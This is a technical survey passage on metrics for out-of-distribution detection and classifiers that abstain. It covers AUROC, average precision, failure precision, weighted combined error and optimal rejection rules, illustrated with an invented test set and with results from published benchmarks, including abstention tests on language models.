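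A developer can find the threshold that accepts 95% of inliers using inliers alone. Finding the threshold that rejects 95% of outliers requires a sample of outliers, and that threshold generally changes from one outlier dataset to the next. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to tuning the threshold on each test dataset, because a deployed system needs a single threshold for all kinds of outliers. In their test of ODIN with house numbers as the outliers, the detector accepted 51% of the house numbers when it rejected 5% of inliers. With a threshold tuned on a separate set of outliers, it rejected 19.6% of inliers and still accepted 17% of the house numbers, so it would have to reject even more inliers to catch 95% of the house numbers.

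### Scores that cover every threshold

AUROC avoids choosing a threshold. With S⁺ for the outlier score of a random outlier, S⁻ for that of a random inlier, and half credit for ties, its formula is

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

This is also the area under the curve that plots recall R against F, the share of inliers rejected. Joining the four points from the invented example to the point where the system rejects everything, R = F = 1, gives an area of 0.894. That is the exact AUROC if inputs between neighbouring thresholds have tied scores. AUROC does not depend on the outlier share, because R and F do not. Switching the positive class and reversing the scores to match also leaves it unchanged.

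The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, does depend on both choices. A common way to compute it is average precision, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* defines as

average precision = Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) · Pⱼ

Here Pⱼ and Rⱼ are precision and recall at the j-th threshold, starting from the most outlier-like inputs, so the sum weights each precision by the recall gained at that step. In the invented example, the sum is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.225 × 0.4625 + 0.075 × 0.20 = 0.649. The last term is for the step to the threshold where the classifier rejects every input. The table gives the sum for other outlier shares, with R and F unchanged.

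| Outlier share | AUROC | Average precision, outliers positive | Average precision, inliers positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.853 |
| 0.20 | 0.894 | 0.649 | 0.956 |
| 0.02 | 0.894 | 0.163 | 0.996 |

*What Information Matters?* (2026), which proposes a detector for graph data, says that AUROC can look too optimistic when outliers are rare and recommends AUPR instead. The bottom row supports this, but only if outliers are the positive class. With inliers as positives, the same detector has an average precision of 0.996, mainly because almost every input is an inlier. *OpenMIBOOD* reports the harmonic mean of the two average precisions, which would be 0.28 in the bottom row. Even with outliers as positives, average precision is a useful guide to performance in deployment only if the test set has a realistic share of outliers. The graph survey addresses this by reporting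 average precision separately for test sets with 10% and 50% outliers.

Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can obscure weak performance at the threshold a system uses. The same survey tested detectors on simulated graphs where half the nodes were outliers. On one set of graphs, with outliers from unseen classes, a detector had an AUROC of 0.611, modestly better than chance. At the threshold that kept 95% of inliers, it accepted 91.6% of outliers (its FPR95), compared with about 95% for random scores. AUROC and FPR95 often agree on which detector is best. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best FPR95 for eight of the nine kinds of anomaly.

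Some papers report *detection error*, the lowest error rate at any threshold when a system only has to separate outliers from inliers. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* computes it as if outliers and inliers were equally common, so it equals the lowest value of ½(F + 1 − R). By this measure, the 40% row is the best of the four in the invented example, at 0.17. But only a fifth of the inputs in that example are outliers, so the 20% row has 120 errors (60 rejected inliers and 60 accepted outliers), while the 40% row has 230. Assuming equal shares therefore favours a threshold that rejects too many inliers.

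None of these scores measures how far apart the two groups are. If every outlier scores above every inlier, AUROC is 1 whether the gap is wide or tiny, yet a tiny gap leaves little room for error in setting the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the *area under the threshold curve*, or AUTC. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, they plot the share of inliers rejected and the share of outliers accepted against the threshold, then average the areas under the two curves. A perfect score is 0, and a detector that cannot separate the groups gets 0.5. With TinyImageNet as the outliers, ODIN beat SNGP, a network with a different output layer, on AUROC (0.991 against 0.974) but had a worse AUTC (0.336 against 0.264).

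AUTC has its own weakness, as they acknowledge, because it changes when someone rescales the scores. For example, squaring scores that lie between 0 and 1 preserves their ranking, and therefore every achievable pair of R and F, but changes the AUTC. A lower AUTC may mean that a threshold is easier to choose, but it does not mean that the detector can catch more outliers for the same number of rejected inliers.

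## Abstentions on inliers and what counts as a justified abstention

OOD precision counts every rejected inlier as a mistake, even one that the classifier would have mislabelled. Abstaining on such an inlier is justified if the rejector is meant to catch every input that the classifier would get wrong, but not if it is meant to catch only outliers.

### Would-be errors as targets

Call an input a *failure* if the classifier would label it wrongly when made to answer. Every outlier is a failure, and so is every inlier that the classifier would mislabel. The invented test set has 200 outliers and 80 such inliers, which makes 280 failures. The wider versions of precision and recall are

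failure precision = rejected failures / all rejected inputs

failure recall = rejected failures / all failures

| Abstention rate | Rejected outliers | Rejected inliers, would have been wrong | Rejected inliers, would have been right | OOD precision | Failure precision | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 140 | 35 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
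| 40% | 185 | 60 | 155 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.875 |

In the 20% row, 30% of the abstentions look wasted when judged by OOD precision, but only 12.5% of all abstentions withheld a correct answer. The wider target makes less difference in the 40% row, because the classifier would have been right on most of the rejected inliers.

The choice of target can reverse the ranking of two rejectors. Suppose a second rejector also abstains on 20% of inputs, rejecting 150 outliers and 50 inliers that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Its OOD precision is higher (0.75 against 0.70), but its failure precision is lower (0.75 against 0.875), and the system gives 130 wrong answers instead of 105. With a fixed classifier and a fixed abstention rate, each extra failure the rejector catches prevents one wrong answer, so failure precision ranks rejectors in the same order as answered accuracy.

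Real outlier detectors tend to reject inliers that the classifier gets wrong. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. FPR95 was between 11% and 37% for separating outliers from correctly classified inliers, and between 39% and 85% for separating them from misclassified inliers. Under either version of FPR95, misclassified inliers get much more outlier-like scores than correctly classified ones, so a disproportionate share of a detector's false alarms are on inliers that were worth rejecting.

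### The case for a single target

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that researchers should treat error detection and outlier detection as one problem. A deployed system typically abstains when a single confidence score falls below a threshold, so that score has to separate inputs the system classifies correctly from all others, which they call "unknown". An input can be unknown even if its class is not. For example, a tiger is unknown to a classifier of tigers and lions if the classifier labels it a lion.

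Kim and colleagues built one of their two benchmarks from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five. They trained the networks on two classes from each group and used the remaining 60 classes as near outliers, such as tulips for a network trained on other flowers. The far outliers were scenes, house numbers, textures and random noise. They compared the maximum softmax probability with ten other methods by the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage and counting accepted outliers as errors. An ensemble of five networks had the lowest error, 73.2%, compared with 77.3% for the softmax baseline. The rates are this high because the test sets contain 29,640 outliers and only 4,000 inliers.

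Methods built for one kind of failure often did badly on the other. Outlier exposure, which trains a network on example outliers, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on house numbers, versus 0.75 for the baseline. But its average error rate on inliers alone was 9.4%, versus 7.5% for the baseline, an increase that testing only outlier detection would miss.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that most work on outlier detection aims to catch a classifier's mistakes but measures how well a score recovers an outlier label that doesn't depend on the classifier's predictions. A score can do better on this test by accepting inliers, even those the classifier mislabels. They want researchers to compare all confidence scores on the classifier's actual failures, using ordinary test images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes,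 and new classes.

In that evaluation, no published method beat softmax baselines across the whole range. One comparison used a vision transformer, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-100. When the new classes came from TinyImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, had an average error rate of 22.2%, against 25.5% for the maximum softmax probability. On new subtypes of known classes, the Mahalanobis distance did far worse, with 15.8% against 7.0% for the maximum softmax probability.

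The drawback of a wider target is that the set of failures now depends on the classifier. If the classifier in the invented example were right on only half of the inliers, there would be 600 failures, and a random rejector would have an expected failure precision of 0.60 instead of 0.28. A training method that damages the classifier can even raise failure precision by adding mistakes that are easy to catch. Both groups raise this problem for AUROC computed on failures and prefer a measure based on the error rate among accepted inputs, which gets worse when the classifier does.

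### What pooling hides

Outliers and hard inliers often need different handling. A reviewer can usually settle a hard inlier by choosing one of the known labels, whereas an outlier may require a new label, a repaired sensor or more training data. The harm from accepting them can also differ, and a count that pools the two hides this difference.

Rejector A, from the 20% row, catches 140 outliers and 35 would-be errors. Rejector B catches 100 outliers and 75 would-be errors. Each rejects 175 failures and 25 inliers that the classifier would have got right, so they have the same failure precision and failure recall. But A accepts 60 outliers and 45 errors, while B accepts 100 outliers and 5 errors. If an accepted outlier does three times as much harm as an accepted error, the total harm is 225 units for A and 305 for B. If an accepted error does three times as much harm as an accepted outlier,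 the total is 195 for A and 115 for B.

The results of Kim and colleagues include a real example of this. OpenMax, a method for recognising unfamiliar classes, had a pooled average error rate of 76.9%, slightly lower than the softmax baseline's 77.3%. On inliers alone, its rate was more than twice the baseline's, 16.3% against 7.5%. This difference has little effect on the pooled rate because a network that classifies 74% of 4,000 inliers correctly makes only about 1,000 errors on them, about 3% of all the failures in the test.

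Jaeger and colleagues also depart from full pooling when they test a score on new classes. They remove misclassified inliers from the test set, since penalising a score for missing them would dilute the focus on the new classes. This weakens the argument for a single number more than the argument for a shared protocol. A tester can count both outliers and would-be errors as failures and still report recall on each. In the 20% row, the failure recall of 0.625 combines 0.70 on outliers and 0.44 on would-be errors.

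### Shifted inputs that the classifier gets right

OOD recall can overstate how well a rejector works when a benchmark labels inputs as outliers merely because they look different from the training data. A classifier trained on photographs of elephants may well recognise a cartoon elephant. If the benchmark counts every cartoon as an outlier, abstaining on that elephant raises recall even when the classifier would have answered correctly.

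Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*. In domain generalisation, a classifier learns from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and must then label images of the same classes from a new domain, such as cartoons. Almost every test image is therefore out of distribution, so a perfect detector of shifted images would reject almost all of them. Müller and colleagues wanted the rejector to accept the shifted images on which the classifier was still competent. They ran 2,592 experiments, one for each combination of 32 such tasks, nine classifiers and nine scores, and set each threshold to accept 95% of images from the training domains.

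They report coverage of the new domain and the accuracy gain, meaning accuracy on accepted images minus accuracy on all images in that domain. These two figures also show how well the rejector chose, because

accuracy on accepted − accuracy on rejected = accuracy gain / share rejected

If this gap is close to zero, the classifier would have been right nearly as often on the rejected images as on the accepted ones. The table applies the formula to the published medians, so the gaps are rough. Deep-KNN scores an image by its distance to nearby training images in the network's feature space.

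| Test collection | Score | Coverage | Accuracy gain (points) | Implied gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (art styles) | Deep-KNN | 66% | 11 | 32 |
| PACS (art styles) | Softmax | 84% | 7 | 44 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | Deep-KNN | 37% | 32 | 51 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | Softmax | 85% | 4 | 27 |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | Deep-KNN | 28% | 4 | 6 |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | Softmax | 60% | 4 | 10 |

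Deep-KNN was justified in rejecting most of the wildlife photographs. On the car interiors, where each domain is a different model of car, most of its abstentions were unnecessary. If the tester labelled every image from the new car an outlier, Deep-KNN would have a recall of 0.72 and the softmax score only 0.40. Yet both raised accuracy by 4 points, and the softmax score let the classifier answer twice as many images. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* reports a more extreme case for a single car, the Tucson, where another feature-based score rejected 80% of the images and the softmax score rejected 37% for the same 2-point gain.

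Distance from the training data can still be a good reason to abstain. When Müller and colleagues added images of unknown classes, up to a quarter of the test set, the two feature-based scores filtered them out better than the softmax score did, and their advantage in accuracy grew with the share of these images. The choice of score should therefore depend on whether a tester expects only new car models or new objects as well.

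### Who decides that an input is an outlier

In most benchmarks, the tester treats everything in one dataset as an inlier and everything in another as an outlier. This is convenient, but the two datasets may share classes. Before using datasets of food, objects and places as far outliers for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, Kim and colleagues removed every class whose name matched an ImageNet class or a close relative of one. This left 32 of the 101 food classes, 45 of the 256 object classes and 82 of the 365 place classes.

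When images are labelled as inliers or outliers by the collection they come from, a detector can also score well by picking up differences in how the images were processed. Earlier work reported an AUROC of 0.98 for the Mahalanobis distance with CIFAR-100 photographs as inliers and scene images as outliers, but shrinking the scenes had left visible artefacts. Kim and colleagues resized the scenes properly, tested them against 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, and got an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance.

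Even in a clean dataset, whether a classifier should reject an input depends on the task. As Kim and colleagues point out, a classifier that separates dogs from cats doesn't need to reject a new breed of dog, but a classifier of dog breeds does. Jaeger and colleagues consider it highly subjective whether an input counts as an outlier when it looks different but keeps its class label. For a classifier of apes and bears, a house number is plainly an outlier, but it is much less clear whether an ape of a breed missing from the training data is one.

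The invented example shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose 50 of the 200 outliers are drawings of cats and dogs, animals the classifier was trained to recognise in photographs, and it would label 40 of the drawings correctly. In the 20% row, the rejector rejects 30 drawings, of which the classifier would have labelled 22 correctly and 8 incorrectly. In the table, every answer and abstention stays the same, and only what counts as a target changes.

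| What the rejector should reject | Targets | Rejected targets | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from another source | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Anything without a known label | 150 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Anything the classifier would get wrong | 240 | 153 | 0.765 | 0.64 |

Recognising the drawings' labels also raises answered accuracy from 0.869 to 0.891, because the classifier accepts 20 of the drawings and gets 18 right. The person who defines the task should therefore set the rule before the test, so that a developer can't pick whichever definition gives the system a better score.

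### Forced answers and missing options in language models

When a language model replies "I don't know", the tester usually doesn't see the answer it would have given, and so cannot tell whether the abstention prevented an error. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves this by making the model give its best guess after each abstention on a factual question. Every question has a checkable answer, so the guess can be graded, and the abstention counts as justified if the guess is wrong.

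They then measure the share of errors intercepted, which is failure recall, and the share of correct answers kept. They combine the two as

J = errors intercepted + correct answers kept − 1

J is 0 for a model that abstains equally often on right and wrong answers, and 1 for a model that abstains on every wrong answer and no right ones. In the invented example, J is 0.33, 0.59 and 0.66 at the three abstention rates. The last increase in abstention prevents 70 failures but loses 130 correct answers. J still rises because the 70 are a quarter of all the failures, while the 130 are only 18% of the correct answers. A user who values each correct answer as much as each prevented failure would prefer the 20% row.

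The I-CALM prompt contains a request for a confidence score, a set of payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining) and five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. Zong and colleagues compared it with a plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, and with a threshold on the model's stated confidence, set to give the same coverage as I-CALM. They used questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

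| Model | Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Errors intercepted | Correct answers kept | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" prompt | 0.290 | 0.220 | 0.877 | 0.468 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini | Confidence threshold | 0.564 | 0.323 | 0.660 | 0.822 | 0.482 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 0.564 | 0.355 | 0.636 | 0.808 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" prompt | 0.704 | 0.325 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.306 |
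| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Confidence threshold | 0.706 | 0.330 | 0.476 | 0.852 | 0.328 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 0.706 | 0.322 | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" prompt | 0.002 | 0.121 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3 8B | Confidence threshold | 0.447 | 0.571 | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.275 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 0.447 | 0.515 | 0.685 | 0.805 | 0.490 |

With the plain instruction, Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions, so it intercepted nearly every error and had by far its lowest error rate, but it kept almost none of its correct answers. I-CALM did better than the confidence threshold on Gemini and Llama and worse on GPT-5 mini. The published average improvement in J, 28.7%, is the mean of an 8% fall, a 16% rise and a 78% rise.

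Forced guesses also have a weakness, because the prompt can change the answers as well as the abstentions. The figures for Llama imply that, counting forced guesses, it answered about 27% of questions correctly under I-CALM and about 31% when simply asked. The 80.5% of correct answers that I-CALM kept is therefore a share of a smaller total. I-CALM still answered more questions correctly than the confidence threshold did, about 22% of all questions against 19%.

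When a separate component decides whether to abstain, the tester doesn't need to ask each question twice, because the model has already answered it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions about text in images and videos, then used the models' internal states to decide whether to show each answer. Their abstention precision, which is the same measure as failure precision, is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, with partial credit for partly correct text.

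Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, use the same term differently. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from published Arctic research, each in two versions. One version offers the correct answer, three wrong ones and an option to abstain. The other replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Abstaining counts as correct only in the version without a correct answer, whatever the model would otherwise have chosen. Eight models answered each version three times, giving 9,312 responses.

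The table shows five of the eight models. The precision column can be calculated from the published abstention rates because the two versions have the same number of questions.

| Model | Abstains, valid option present | Abstains, no valid option | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 0.51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 0.57 |
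| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.00 |

Removing the correct answer raised the abstention rate by an average of 5 points across the eight models, and the rise was statistically significant for only two, Astra and Fable 5.1. Abstaining at random would give a precision of 0.50, so most of the models that abstained often were barely better than chance at detecting that the right answer was missing. Terra's perfect precision comes from about nine abstentions in more than 1,100 responses. No Arctic expert checked the questions, so some of the options marked wrong may be right.

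The recall that Wilcox and colleagues report is inconsistent with their precision. Its denominator includes wrong answers to questions that had a valid option, as if the model should have abstained on them. But their precision counts an abstention on such a question as a mistake. A model that doesn't know the answer to an answerable question therefore lowers its recall if it answers wrongly and its precision if it abstains.

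This matters most for Astra. The published figures imply that when a valid option was present, it answered about 34% of questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, and abstained on 63%. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained, was right on about 57%. If Astra would also have been right on 57% when forced to choose, about three fifths of its "false" abstentions would have avoided an error. Counting those as justified would raise its precision from 0.54 to about 0.83. Without forced answers, we can't tell whether Astra was overcautious or abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. A second prompt requiring an answer after each abstention, as in I-CALM, would settle this.

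## The weighted combined error

Failure precision and failure recall count an accepted outlier and a misclassified inlier as equally bad. When one does more harm, a tester can weight the two mistakes differently and add them up.

### The sum and the outlier cost

On a test set, the weighted sum is

weighted sum = (1 − c) × misclassified accepted inliers + c × accepted outliers

The outlier cost c sets an exchange rate: one accepted outlier counts as much as c/(1 − c) misclassified inliers. The two mistakes count equally at c = 0.5. At c = 0.75 one accepted outlier is as costly as three misclassified inliers, and at c = 0.9 it is as costly as nine. With c = 0.75, the invented test set gives these sums:

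| Abstention rate | Misclassified accepted inliers | Accepted outliers | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 200 | 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 200 = 170 |
| 10% | 65 | 120 | 0.25 × 65 + 0.75 × 120 = 106.25 |
| 20% | 45 | 60 | 0.25 × 45 + 0.75 × 60 = 56.25 |
| 40% | 20 | 15 | 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 15 = 16.25 |

Papers divide this sum by various totals to get an error rate, but the weights mean the same thing before the division.

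Outliers make up most of the sum in every row, from 150 of the 170 points at 0% abstention to 11.25 of the 16.25 at 40%. In the 20% row, a classifier that halved the 45 errors would lower the sum by only about 5.6, while rejecting eight more outliers would lower it by 6. At this setting, the sum mainly measures how many outliers the classifier fails to reject.

The exchange rate also depends on whether the formula uses counts or rates. The SCOD objective weights the share of inliers that the system accepts and misclassifies against the share of outliers that it accepts. In the invented test set, one more misclassified inlier raises the first share by 1/800, while one more accepted outlier raises the second by 1/200. At c = 0.75, an accepted outlier therefore counts as much as 3 × 4 = 12 misclassified inliers, instead of the three it would equal if the formula used counts. *Plugin estimators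 for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* states its objective in rates but computes its metric from counts. The two agree in its main tests, which have equal numbers of inliers and outliers. If c is meant to set the relative weight of a single mistake, the formula should use counts from a test set with a realistic outlier share.

### From Chow's reject cost to the outlier cost

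Weighting a classifier's decisions by their consequences predates the interest in outliers. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated the reading of smudged or badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a weight to the consequences of each decision in advance, then looks for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow also proposed minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate, which needs no weights. Highleyman (1962) considered a simple set of weights in which every wrong label has the same weight, every rejection has a smaller weight, and right labels have zero weight.

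If a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs c₀, the expected cost is

Pr(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + c₀ · Pr(r(x) = 1)

Chow's rule minimises the weighted combined error by rejecting an input when the probability of its top label is below 1 − c₀. The expected penalty for answering is the chance of being wrong, and the penalty for rejecting is c₀. With c₀ = 0.3 and a top label that is 65% likely to be right, the expected penalty is 0.35 for answering and 0.3 for rejecting, so the system should reject. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed how the error and rejection rates change together under this rule, and that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate.

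If rejections have a high enough weight, abstaining never lowers the combined error. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2004) derives the limit for classifiers with two labels. When both kinds of wrong label have the same weight, rejection is worthwhile only if its weight is at most half that of a mistake, since the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time. When the two kinds of mistake have weights a and b, the limit is ab/(a + b). With weights of 2 and 1, for example, the limit is 2/3.

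These schemes have no separate penalty for outliers. Xia and Bouganis added one in 2022. Their formula assigns a penalty of 0 to a correctly classified inlier, β to a misclassified accepted inlier and 1 − β to an accepted outlier. Their β is therefore 1 − c, and β = 0.75 penalizes a misclassified inlier three times as much as an accepted outlier. In the 20% row, this setting gives 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 60 = 48.75 instead of 56.25.

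*Learning to reject meets OOD detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, January 2023) gives a misclassified accepted inlier a weight of 1, a rejected inlier a weight of α and an accepted outlier a weight of β, so β now applies to outliers instead of inliers. Its experiments set β = 5, which is equivalent to c = 5/6. The printed formula for the "OOD-weighted combined error" mistakenly has "y = h(x)" where it should have "y ≠ h(x)". Read literally, it counts correct predictions rather than errors, so the 20% row would score 695 + 5 × 60 = 995 before division, instead of 45 + 5 × 60 = 345.

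The version published at the ICLR 2024 conference uses the weights 1 − c and c, and counts an accepted outlier as three misclassified inliers instead of five. Franc and colleagues also use weights that add up to 1, but apply them to rates: the selective risk and the share of outliers accepted. The table shows how the notations correspond.

| Source | Weight on misclassified accepted inliers | Weight on accepted outliers | Outlier cost c |
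|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Bouganis | β | 1 − β | 1 − β |
| Narasimhan and colleagues, January 2023 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 |
| *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* | 1 − c | c | 0.75 in the main tests |
| Franc and colleagues, 2024 | 1 − α, on the selective risk | α, on the share of outliers accepted | α, as a weight on rates |

### Why abstentions need a limit or a price

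The weighted sum has no term for abstentions, so in the example it falls at every step and would reach 0 if the system rejected all 1,000 inputs. A developer therefore has to limit abstentions, as *Plugin estimators* does with its budget, or add a penalty for them to the sum.

Suppose each rejected inlier adds 0.3 to the sum.

| Abstention rate | Weighted sum | Rejected inliers | Added cost | Total |
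|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 170 | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| 10% | 106.25 | 20 | 6 | 112.25 |
| 20% | 56.25 | 60 | 18 | 74.25 |
| 40% | 16.25 | 215 | 64.5 | 80.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 800 | 240 | 240 |

Rejecting everything goes from the best of the five rows to the worst. Among the other four, the best setting moves from 40% to 20%. Going from 20% to 40% lowers the weighted sum by 40 but rejects another 155 inliers, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty per rejected inlier is below 40/155, or about 0.26. Above that, the 20% row is the best of the five until the penalty reaches 1.25. The abstention rate can therefore double after a small change in the penalty, yet may stay the same after a large one. Pietraszek likewise found in simulations that the penalty for abstaining had a large effect on how often the classifier abstained.

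An abstention penalty of 0.3 is high in this example because misclassifying an inlier adds only 0.25 to the total. Rejecting an inlier that the classifier is certain to get wrong would raise the total by 0.05, so abstaining is worthwhile only for catching outliers. A user who also wants to send hard inliers to a reviewer has to set the penalty below 0.25. At 0.1, for example, the 40% row is best again, with a total of 37.75 against 62.25 for the 20% row.

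The penalty for rejection so far applies only to inliers. If it represents a reviewer's time, it should apply to rejected outliers too. A penalty of 0.3 for every rejection gives totals of 170, 136.25, 116.25 and 136.25 for the first four rows. This ranks the settings exactly as if only rejected inliers were penalized and the weight on accepted outliers were 0.45 instead of 0.75. The weight falls to 0.45 because rejecting an outlier still avoids a penalty of 0.75 but now adds one of 0.3.

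A limit on total abstentions works in much the same way. Narasimhan and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising under a constraint, to turn this limit into a penalty for each abstention. A tighter limit generally means a higher penalty. Anyone who sets a limit therefore also sets a penalty, usually without knowing its value.

The most general of these schemes is the 2023 cost model from Franc and colleagues, introduced earlier. Its losses are:

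| Input | System answers | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Inlier | 0 if right, 1 if wrong (or another loss suited to the task) | ε₁ |
| Outlier | ε₂ | ε₃ |

Both cost schemes in the example fit this table once we divide every cost by 0.25, so that a wrong label on an inlier costs 1. An accepted outlier then costs ε₂ = 3 and a rejected inlier costs ε₁ = 1.2. The cost of a rejected outlier, ε₃, is 0 if only rejected inliers have a cost and 1.2 if every rejection does. Setting ε₁ above ε₃ would make sense if rejecting an inlier turns away a legitimate customer as well as using a reviewer's time. ε₂ and ε₃ affect which rejector is best only through their difference, because every outlier incurs one cost or the other.

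### The best rejection rule

Once abstentions have a price, we can work out which inputs a system should reject. Let w be the weight on misclassified accepted inliers, v the weight on accepted outliers and p the price of a rejected inlier. The quantity to minimise is

w · Pr(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0 | inlier) + v · Pr(r(x) = 0 | outlier) + p · Pr(r(x) = 1 | inlier)

With no budget linking one decision to another, the total is lowest when the system makes the cheaper decision on each input separately. Write P_in(x) and P_out(x) for how common the input x is among inliers and among outliers (their probability densities), and conf(x) for the true probability that the top label is right if x is an inlier. Then:

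- Accepting x adds w · (1 − conf(x)) · P_in(x) + v · P_out(x) to the total.
- Rejecting x adds p · P_in(x).

The system should reject x when accepting it adds more. Dividing both sides by P_in(x) gives the rule:

reject x if w · (1 − conf(x)) + v · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > p

The left side is the weighted chance of error plus the weighted outlier-to-inlier density ratio. If P_in(x) = 0, the input can only be an outlier, so the system should reject it.

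The table applies the rule to three inputs with w = 0.3, v = 0.6 and p = 0.1.

| Confidence | Density ratio | Weighted chance of error | Weighted density ratio | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.045 | Accept |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.120 | 0.135 | Reject |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.126 | Reject |

A threshold on confidence alone cannot produce these decisions, because two of the inputs have the same confidence, 0.95, and the system should accept only one of them. A threshold on the density ratio alone also fails. The system should reject the input with a confidence of 0.60, but that input has the lowest ratio, so any threshold that rejected it would also reject the input that the system should accept.

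Rearranging the rule shows how much confidence the system needs before it answers. With these weights, it should reject an input if

conf(x) < 0.667 + 2 × density ratio

At a density ratio of 0.05, the system needs a confidence of about 0.77 to accept an input. At a ratio above 1/6, it would need a confidence above 1, so it should reject the input however confident the classifier is. Narasimhan and colleagues describe this as Chow's rule with a threshold that depends on the input. If v = 0, the threshold is the same for every input, which is Chow's original rule. If w = 0, only the density ratio matters, as in pure outlier detection.

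A threshold on confidence can still be optimal if the density ratio always falls as confidence rises, because the classifier is then least confident on the most outlier-like inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues give examples where this fails. In one, inliers cluster around zero on a line, outliers are spread evenly along it, and the boundary between the two inlier classes is at zero. Inputs far from zero are probably outliers, because few inliers lie there, but the classifier labels them with high confidence. A confidence threshold first rejects inputs near zero, where inliers are most common. In another example, outliers come from a class missing from the training data and tend to have higher top-label probabilities than inliers, so a confidence threshold tends to reject inliers first.

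Both Franc and colleagues and *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* show that the optimal rule adds a term based on confidence to a term based on an outlier score. Xia and Bouganis's method, SIRC, multiplies the two terms instead. The optimality result assumes that the scores are accurate, and with a poor estimate the rule can do much worse than confidence alone. *Plugin estimators* reports an experiment with ImageNet photographs as inliers and celebrity portraits as outliers. Confidence alone gave an area of 0.241 under the curve of combined error against abstention rate, where lower is better. Adding an estimate of the density ratio reduced the area to 0.145 with one outlier score but increased it to 0.337 with another.

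Estimating the density ratio is hard because a developer rarely has a representative sample of outliers. Franc and colleagues prove that no method trained on inliers alone can guarantee a near-optimal result for every possible distribution of inliers and outliers. Both research groups therefore also test methods that use unlabelled inputs, such as those a deployed system receives, which mix inliers and outliers. If a share m of that mixture are inliers, then

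P_out(x)/P_in(x) = (P_mix(x)/P_in(x) − m) / (1 − m)

where P_mix(x) is the density of x in the mixture. This makes small errors matter when outliers are rare. With m = 0.9, density ratios of 0.05 and 0.20 correspond to values of 0.905 and 0.920 for P_mix(x)/P_in(x). For an input with a confidence of 0.95, an estimate that is off by less than 2% could turn a correct acceptance into a rejection.

The outlier share π enters the rule if the weights are costs per input instead of weights on rates. In Franc and colleagues' 2023 version, the optimal rule is to reject x if

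expected loss of answering, if x is an inlier + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > ε₁

When half the inputs are outliers, π/(1 − π) is 1 and nothing changes. When a fifth are outliers, it is 0.25. If the weights in the table of three inputs were penalties per input, the input with a density ratio of 0.20 would then have a weighted ratio of 0.03 instead of 0.12. Its sum would be 0.045, so the system should now accept it. The system should reject fewer inputs when outliers are rarer, even if each outlier does as much harm as before.

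### Where the costs could come from

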